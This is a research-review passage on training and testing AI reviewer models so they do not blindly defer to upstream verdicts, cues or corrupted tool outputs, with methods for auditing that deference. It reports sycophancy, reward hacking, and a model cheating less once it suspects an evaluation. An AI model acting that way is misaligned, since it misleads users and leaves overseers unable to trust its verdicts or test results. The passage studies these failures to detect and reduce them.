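Llama's results show why the matched versions matter. After DPO on only prompts with wrong text, Llama answered 70.9% of clean questions correctly, but only 56.4% when the prompt included correct text. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the prompt suggested. Qwen did not develop this problem.

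SCOPE resists wrong text only slightly better than a warning does. Its advantage is that it did not lower accuracy in any other condition. Each method had a single training run, so gaps of one or two points may be due to chance.

The SCOPE objective doesn't require the model to weigh the added text. If a model can answer a question without that text, it can prefer *r⁺* in all four versions by ignoring it, and 1,311 of Qwen's 1,393 preferred responses came from the clean version. Correct text still helped the trained models, raising Qwen's accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 before training, and Llama's by 8.0, compared with 9.0.

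Hiding the text is still better unless its source is quite reliable. If the text is correct in a share *q* of cases, showing it to the trained Qwen raises accuracy when:

*98.1q + 80.7(1 − q) > 95.0*

This requires *q* to be above 82%. Before training, the threshold was 90%. For Llama, training lowered it from 63% to 53%.

The evidence that SCOPE transfers to new cues is weak. On 300 questions where a user stated a belief, Qwen echoed the user's error 18.0% of the time before and after SCOPE, and Llama's rate went from 14.3% to 14.0%. Llama improved by 10 points on arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts, but DPO on wrong text alone gave almost the same gain. Sun and colleagues did not train any larger models.

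SCOPE repaired 188 of the 331 questions on which wrong text had misled Qwen. In one that it didn't repair, five people split a $100 restaurant bill with 7% tax and a 20% tip on the pre-tax amount, so each owes (100 + 7 + 20) / 5 = $25.40. The trained model answered the other three versions correctly but followed a fluent search snippet to a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues consider coherent wrong evidence the hardest case. After training, false answer keys still flipped 30.4% of Qwen's correct answers and false retrieved documents 24.7%, compared with 6.8% for users' beliefs. An upstream verdict looks more like an answer key than a user's opinion.

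### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

*Consistency training* explicitly trains a model to ignore a biasing cue. Chua and colleagues introduced one version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The model answers a question without the cue and is then trained to give the same response when the cue is present. Nobody has to supply correct answers. Training on one kind of bias also reduced eight others.

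Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to several Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. They also tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its words. This minimises the average, over layers and shared parts of the prompt, of:

*‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²*

Here *h* is the activation in the model being trained and *h₀* is the one in the starting model. Both methods made Gemini less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. But the tests used only wrong suggestions and questions with no suggestion, so they could not show whether the models had also stopped adopting correct ones.

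Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training teaches models to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, which match the model's words, activations, attention patterns or rate of giving the suggested answer. On questions that the models got wrong unaided, the researchers suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by similar amounts. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller than the drop for wrong ones to 7 points larger.

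The team also used correctness to build the training data. In one variant, they kept target answers that were right, corrected wrong targets when the cue was right, and dropped the rest. Gemma trained this way stayed more responsive to correct cues, but also to wrong ones.

The effect depended on where the cue appeared. In training, every cue came before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, the methods that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of harmful cue following. An engineer who trained a reviewer with the score above the item could therefore lose most of the benefit by moving the score below the item. Varying the cue's position during training helped with cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

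Training also had a weaker effect on five new cue types than on the trained one, and on Llama the word-matching method had almost no effect on the new types. This differs from Chua and colleagues' result, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues asked models for a single letter, whereas the original method was designed for models that reason before answering.

The same trade-off appears with other remedies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models between giving in to users and accepting useful new information. Prompts and steering that reduced one tended to reduce the other. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that the two behaviours rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads, which may explain the trade-off.

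Consistency training can strengthen a fault because it trains the model to match its own answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the methods that reduced *reward hacking* (for example, gaming a test instead of doing the task) made sycophancy worse.

Perfect consistency would still be the wrong goal when the upstream verdict contains information that the reviewer lacks. Suppose the reviewer from the odds calculation at the start reads all 10,000 items, including those the detector did not flag:

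| Rule for condemning an item | Bad items missed | Fine items condemned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer reads it as bad** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| **Never** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **The detector flags it and the reviewer reads it as bad** | 19 | 50 | 69 |

A reviewer that trusts only its own reading is perfectly consistent, and so is one that condemns nothing, because both ignore the flag. A reviewer that uses the flag makes fewer errors than either.

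Consistency is a sensible goal if the label is worthless, or if software will combine the two verdicts later, as in Anthropic's jailbreak filter. But removing every trace of the label achieves consistency without any training, so the training is mainly useful when nobody can keep the label from reaching the reviewer.

### Teaching a model what a source is worth

Balancing correct and wrong cues keeps a model from learning to contradict every cue, but it doesn't teach the model to weigh them. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on two-option questions. Each prompt included a claim that most people chose a particular option, and that option was correct half the time. Every correct answer earned a reward. When the named option was wrong, the model also received a bonus for answering correctly or a penalty for following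 the claim. When the named option was correct, the model received a penalty for rejecting it but no bonus for choosing it.

A claim that is right half the time on a two-option question carries no information, so a model does best to ignore it. Wang and colleagues wanted their models to learn this. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy with misleading claims from 70.1% to 83.3%. It also helped against appeals to authority and distracting text, on other question sets and on an 8-billion-parameter model.

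Part of the gain came from the model getting better at answering the questions. On the validation set, its accuracy without any claim rose from 66% to 81%. Its accuracy with a correct claim rose only from 71% to 78%, so the model no longer benefited from correct claims.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) explains why common training data can't teach models to tell good sources from bad ones. In that data, the preferred response is to hold firm against a bare assertion and update on testimony that gives reasons, whether or not the source is reliable. As the weight on updating increased, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of worthless ones fell from 85% to 0%. The untrained model accepted 67% of reliable sources and rejected 52% of worthless ones, discriminating better than any of these trained versions.

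They then stated each source's reliability in the prompt. Suppose the model's own evidence gives its answer a probability *p*, and a source that is right with probability *r* says the opposite. With two possible answers, the odds that the model's answer is right become:

*p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r*

These odds fall below 1 exactly when *r* is greater than *p*, so the model should change its answer only if the source is more reliable than its own evidence. A source with 75% reliability should change an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%, so a model can't learn a fixed response to the number 75.

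Preference training on such cases raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. The untrained model reached 72% when told the rule, and supervised imitation reached only 50%. The trained model's reliability threshold rose with the strength of its own evidence, though it was about 0.1 too high. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

The training generalized unevenly to other formats. The model made the right decision in 81% of cases when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but in only 43% when it gave a frequency such as "3 of 4". It was right 66% of the time on reliability values between those used in training.

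The synthetic evidence in this experiment came with an exact strength. A pipeline would need a similar figure, but a reviewer reading a fraud case has none for its own judgment. A pipeline would also need reliable accuracy figures for its detectors. The trained model relied on the accuracy stated in the source's testimony instead of a separate audit of its record, so it would give too much weight to a detector that overstated its accuracy.

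### When a tool returns the wrong answer

Search engines and other tools rarely show how reliable a result is. Yang and colleagues tested how 14 models handle corrupted results from web search, a code executor and a *sub-agent* (another language model that reads a document and reports back). They changed only the part of each result that mattered to the answer. For example, a search page might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

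The models repeated plausible corrupted content in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of sub-agent summaries and 35.5% of code-executor runs. On items they had answered correctly without the tool, the rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. They often showed signs of noticing the problem. When two Qwen reasoning models gave the corrupted number in code-executor runs, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning at least 88% of the time and the correct value at least 64% of the time.

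Some reliance on a sub-agent is reasonable. In a reading test, seven models answered correctly 40.3% of the time without a report and 99.2% of the time with a correct one. But when the report was altered, they gave its false answer 94.7% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of the models: compare results with what you know, run a different check if something conflicts, or tell the user about conflicts. Each cell gives accuracy with correct results, followed by adoption of corrupted ones:

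| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| **Sub-agent** | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| **Code executor** | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Comparing lowered adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it reduced accuracy by 3 to 4 points when the tool was right. Verification caused no such loss on average, which fits the earlier success of separate claim checking with code auditors.

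Reliability labels had a smaller effect. When told to consider the labels, the models adopted 70.3% of corrupted search results marked "low" and 74.9% of those marked "high". They still adopted 71.5% when the stated reliability was 0.10. All the results in this test were corrupted, so it doesn't show how often a "low" label would lead models to reject correct results.

The team also trained three models on search tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points in accuracy with correct results, followed by the change in adoption of corrupted ones:

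| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised, correct results only** | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| **Supervised, with examples of resistance** | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| **DPO** | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models without a large loss of accuracy, but the reductions were small, and only Qwen's was clearly larger than chance would produce.

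The experiment doesn't isolate why training did so little, but the training data point to several possible reasons. The training sets were small, with 327 preference pairs for DPO and 64 examples of resistance for supervised training, whereas SCOPE used at least 5,572 pairs. Qwen3-30B wrote the supervised and DPO examples for all three models, which may explain why supervised training hurt the other two more. Examples that contain only correct results also teach a model that trusting the tool works. The DPO pairs contained only corrupted results, so they had no matched controls.

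Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers under both correct and corrupted search results, but it barely changed how often the models adopted the corrupted ones. A plausible false result can look just like a true one, and no reward can teach a model to tell them apart if it has nothing to check them against. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also gave up answers they could produce correctly without the search results.

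*Activation steering* changes a model's internal state while it generates an answer, without retraining. For the code executor, Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between activations after corrupted results and after correct ones, then added that average to the model's activations as it worked on new problems. Even when a model had accepted the result, a simple classifier could use its activations to tell corrupted results from correct ones almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.993).

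A gentle push lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of corrupted results from 58% to 45%. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 23% to 29%, and its accuracy did not fall when the results were correct. The same setting lowered Gemma's adoption by only 3 points and cut its accuracy on problems with corrupted results from 17% to 7%. At the strongest setting, Qwen adopted 3% of corrupted results, but its accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%.

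## Testing whether a reviewer judges independently

A team that trains or prompts a reviewer to resist upstream verdicts still has to test whether it does. A low flip rate is not enough, because judges that flagged everything, flagged nothing or returned no verdict have also had low flip rates. A better test changes the upstream verdict and the evidence separately, and compares the results with how often the reviewer contradicts itself.

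### Running the test

The team first collects cases with known answers from the pipeline's own work, about half of them bad and half fine. Cases from another field are a poor substitute because cues can affect verdicts differently there. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, planted cues changed verdicts more on creative writing than on factual answers.

The team then gathers the evidence once and builds every prompt from the stored copy. Otherwise an investigating agent might look up different things each time, and the new evidence could change the verdict. The hardware should stay the same too. When Chaughule and colleagues ran the same Llama 8B weights on two machines, the judge gave the same flag in 97.5% of 479 paired calls. A team that ran the blind condition on one machine and the labelled condition on another could see one verdict in 40 change even if the label had no effect.

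The reviewer judges each case under these conditions:

| Condition | Evidence | Upstream verdict | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind, two sets of five calls** | Original | Hidden | The reviewer's own verdict and its inconsistency |
| **Correct, five calls** | Original | Right | Helpful corrections |
| **Flipped, five calls** | Original | Wrong | Harmful flips |
| **Placebo, five calls** | Original | A note with no information, in the same place | The effect of any added text |
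| **Swapped facts, five calls** | Decisive facts changed | Same as in the original case | Whether the evidence affects the verdict |

Each verdict is the majority result of five calls. Comparing the two blind sets shows how often a majority verdict changes by chance. With 200 cases, the whole test takes 6,000 calls.

To swap the facts, someone rewrites the case so that the right answer changes and everything else stays the same. If a customer's salary explains a series of deposits, for instance, the new version removes the salary. The result is the counterpart of the score effect in the money-laundering audit:

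*evidence effect = share condemned with incriminating facts − share condemned with innocent facts*

The upstream verdict is the same in both terms. The table compares three imaginary reviewers with three of the judges that Chaughule and colleagues tested with the pipeline's prompt on written laundering cases. The judges' evidence effects are approximate, calculated from the published score effects and error rates.

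| Reviewer | Score effect | Evidence effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Always copies the score** | 100% | 0% |
| **Always gives the same answer** | 0% | 0% |
| **Reads only the evidence, without error** | 0% | 100% |
| **Llama 8B** | 96% | 4% |
| **Qwen 14B** | 42% | 58% |
| **Llama 70B** | 15% | 83% |

The team should report false assurances and false alarms separately. The code auditors were more easily misled by assurances and the agent judges mostly by alarms, so a combined rate could hide a serious weakness to one or the other.

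### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a check that should find nothing if the experiment works as intended. Chaughule and colleagues paired their claims with such controls and stated in advance which result would count as a failure.

As one control, software searched all 120 blind prompts for leaked scores, checking every way each score could be written, such as 0.9 and 0.90. The scan ignored the text of the regulatory clauses, where the same number could appear for unrelated reasons. A similar scan checked prompts containing a false score for the real one, because showing the judge both scores would change the test.

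A scan can find only the spellings someone thought to search for, so it would miss a score that another component had turned into the words "elevated risk". Chaughule and colleagues also injected different scores upstream and checked that the blind prompt stayed identical. This test catches any route from the score to the prompt that is still active, whatever form the information takes.

Neither control can detect information that entered the evidence before the team froze it, so Chaughule and colleagues also tried to predict each case's score group from the shape of its evidence. A model with 14 features and few cases might find a pattern by luck, so they shuffled the group labels 1,000 times and repeated the prediction each time. If predictions on the shuffled labels had been much better or worse than guessing, the prediction method would have been faulty. The reported p-value of 0.001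 is about the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can produce.

They also inserted false scores into a record to confirm that none of the 14 features changed. If one had, the prediction might have been based directly on the score.

Some of the other controls could fail only if the code was wrong. For example, a rule that never fires must receive zero credit. Chaughule and colleagues label these controls separately because passing them is evidence about the software, not about the judge.

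### How many cases are enough

Suppose that 20 of 200 verdicts change when the reviewer sees the flipped label. The observed rate is 10%, but a different 200 cases would give a different number. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate:

*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is 0.10, *n* is 200 and *z* is 1.96, so the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. Reporting the directions separately can widen the intervals. If 17 of the 20 changes came from 100 bad cases with a false assurance and 3 from 100 fine cases with a false alarm, the intervals would be 10.9% to 25.5% for false assurances and 1.0% to 8.5% for false alarms.

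If no verdicts change, the rate could still be above zero. The highest plausible rate, *r*, is the one at which 200 cases would show no changes 5% of the time:

*(1 − r)²⁰⁰ = 0.05*

This gives a limit of 1.5%, or 1,500 changed verdicts in 100,000 similar cases. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no changes. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, so if the upstream verdict was wrong in all of them, it doesn't cover cases where that verdict is right. The detector in the 100,000-item example raises 4,950 false alarms, and 1.5% of those is about 74 changed verdicts.

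Judging the same cases repeatedly doesn't replace adding more cases. If 40 cases are judged five times each and none of their verdicts changes, the sample size is still 40, and the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 7.2%.

The direction of the changes helps to separate deference from noise. If the label has no effect, the blind and labelled verdicts come from the same process, so a chance difference is equally likely to go either way. Suppose 18 of the 20 changes are towards the label and 2 away. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in 10,000. Ten changes in each direction would look like noise, even though the flip rate would still be 10%.

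### Why a pass can mislead

Swapping the facts exposes a reviewer that always gives the same answer, but a reviewer that responds to evidence can still make the same mistakes as the upstream model. To check for this, the team can take a random sample of cases and compare the upstream model's errors with those the reviewer makes without seeing the upstream verdict. If the errors coincide, the reviewer is a weak second opinion even though it doesn't depend on that verdict.

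Testing with frozen evidence can also miss deference. If the investigator saw the score, it may have influenced the file that the reviewer reads in every condition. To check for this, the team would have to rerun the whole pipeline with a false score, which means running each investigation twice.

A reviewer may find planted conflicts easier than real ones. A low score on an obviously criminal case is easy to dismiss, but a real detector is more likely to be wrong when the evidence is confusing, which is also when people and models tend to defer most. A fairer test uses the upstream component's real past errors, with their original scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with the 222 compliance cases that Llama had labelled wrongly.

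A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Such awareness can change behaviour. In tentative results from peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), adding one line about a benchmark measuring behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. That experiment measured cheating, so it is unknown whether a reviewer also defers less when it suspects a test.

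### Planting known cases in live traffic

Airports have long tested human reviewers during ordinary work. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the security screener spots it, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. The system also records each screener's *hit rate*, the share of planted threats they find. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

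Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's planted images, deliberately including extra images that had been missed. After correcting for this, they found that screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where a terrorist would be unlikely to leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share rated unrealistic was 65% for images with threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with threats in a bag.

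Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test. A pipeline's planted cases may have the same limitation. They could show that a new version of a reviewer is worse than the old one without giving a reliable estimate of how many real errors it misses.

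To plant a case, engineers can take an old item with a settled answer, attach a wrong upstream verdict and send it through the normal queue. They need a record of which items are planted, hidden from the reviewer, so that software can stop the result from freezing an account or removing a post. Outdated dates or identifiers can reveal that a case is planted. Engineers also need to replace planted cases from time to time, in case they end up in a later model's training data.

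Some benefits of the airport system don't carry over to models. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and planted images make them appear more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments on whether planted targets directly improve the detection of rare ones. Feedback on the planted images may also motivate screeners. A model that judges each item in a fresh call has no memory of earlier planted cases, so planting them measures its performance without improving it.

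### Sending a random share to blind review

Planted cases have known answers but may look artificial. A random sample of live items avoids that problem. The reviewer judges each sampled item twice, once with the upstream verdict hidden and once with it shown. The pipeline can keep acting on the verdict it normally uses, so the check adds only the cost of the extra calls.

This measures the flip rate on real traffic without any correct labels. People then need to settle only the disagreements, because agreement between the two verdicts can't affect the comparison. With two possible answers, exactly one verdict is right in each disagreement. If the verdicts differ on a share *d* of items, and the one given with the label shown is right in a share *q* of those, then:

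*change in accuracy from showing the label = d × (2q − 1)*

In the 100,000-item example, the reviewer that copies 80% of flags would confirm 84% of flagged items when shown the flag. If it judged as well as the independent reviewer when blind, it would confirm only 22% without the flag. The two verdicts would differ on 3,636 of the 5,850 flagged items (*d* = 62%), and the verdict given with the flag shown would be right on 72 of those (*q* = 2%). Showing the flag would therefore lower accuracy on flagged items by about 60 percentage points. A sample of 100 flagged items would be enough to reveal a gap this large.

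The sample should include items that the detector did not flag. If it contains only flagged items, the reviewer can infer the upstream verdict from an item's presence in the sample, and nobody looks for the bad items that the detector missed. Finding those requires reviewing many items when bad ones are rare. In the example, the detector leaves 94,150 items unflagged, 100 of them bad, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain about one bad item.

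### Signs of deference inside the model

Behavioural tests show that a label changed a verdict, but not how it did so. If the model has open weights, researchers can also examine its internal activations. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) did this to study anchoring in four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones and put a sentence about a slot machine before each question. The sentence contained either a number or a row of Xs of the same length. A model gives each option an internal score before it answers, and the team measured:

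*m = score of the correct option − score of the option matching the slot machine's number*

The number lowered *m* on average in every model. To find where this happened, the team ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated effect on *m*. They then ran the prompt with the Xs, kept the activity on the top-ranked connections and replaced all other activity with the activity from the prompt with the number. If the top-ranked connections account for the effect, *m* should stay close to its value without the number.

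On a scale where 1 means very few connections are enough, the best method scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the equivalent method for whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend on how information moves between components, and there may be no single anchoring part to switch off. The important connections were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but earlier in the Llama models. The Llama result fits what Huang and colleagues found.

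Further training can change which connections matter. For low numbers, the top 5% of connections found in the base Qwen model preserved 92% of the difference in *m*. The top 5% found in its instruction-tuned version preserved only 29% when tested in the base model. A monitor built on such connections would therefore need retesting after each model update.

A signal that researchers can read inside a model may also have little influence on its answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then had a user doubt their answers. The researchers trained probes to detect when a model was abandoning a correct answer. In Gemma 3 4B, probes on the MLP layers were up to 97.3% accurate. Yet steering the model with what these probes had learned slightly raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers,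 from 40.7% to 43.9%.

Steering a few attention heads, which move information between words, worked better. It reduced wrong reversals to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of Llama's improvement may not be specific to sycophancy, because steering attention heads in a random direction also lowered its rate to 42.7%. On two other question sets, Llama's rate fell by only 5 and 7 percentage points. Gemma's fell by 8 points on one and by less than a point on the other.

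*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a judge's activations can contain useful information that its verdict does not reflect. Across 64 open-weight judges, small probes of these activations matched human preferences more often than the judges' verdicts did on pairs of answers chosen to mislead. The advantage largely disappeared on tasks without misleading surface features, and the paper leaves open whether the judges used the information the probes found.

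None of these experiments involved a classifier's score in a review pipeline. A monitor for deference would also have to distinguish a reviewer that copied the score from one that gave it the right weight, since the score affects the verdict in both cases. Researchers could use label-flip results to train such a probe, but they would then have to show that it works on new items and on upstream verdicts in other formats.
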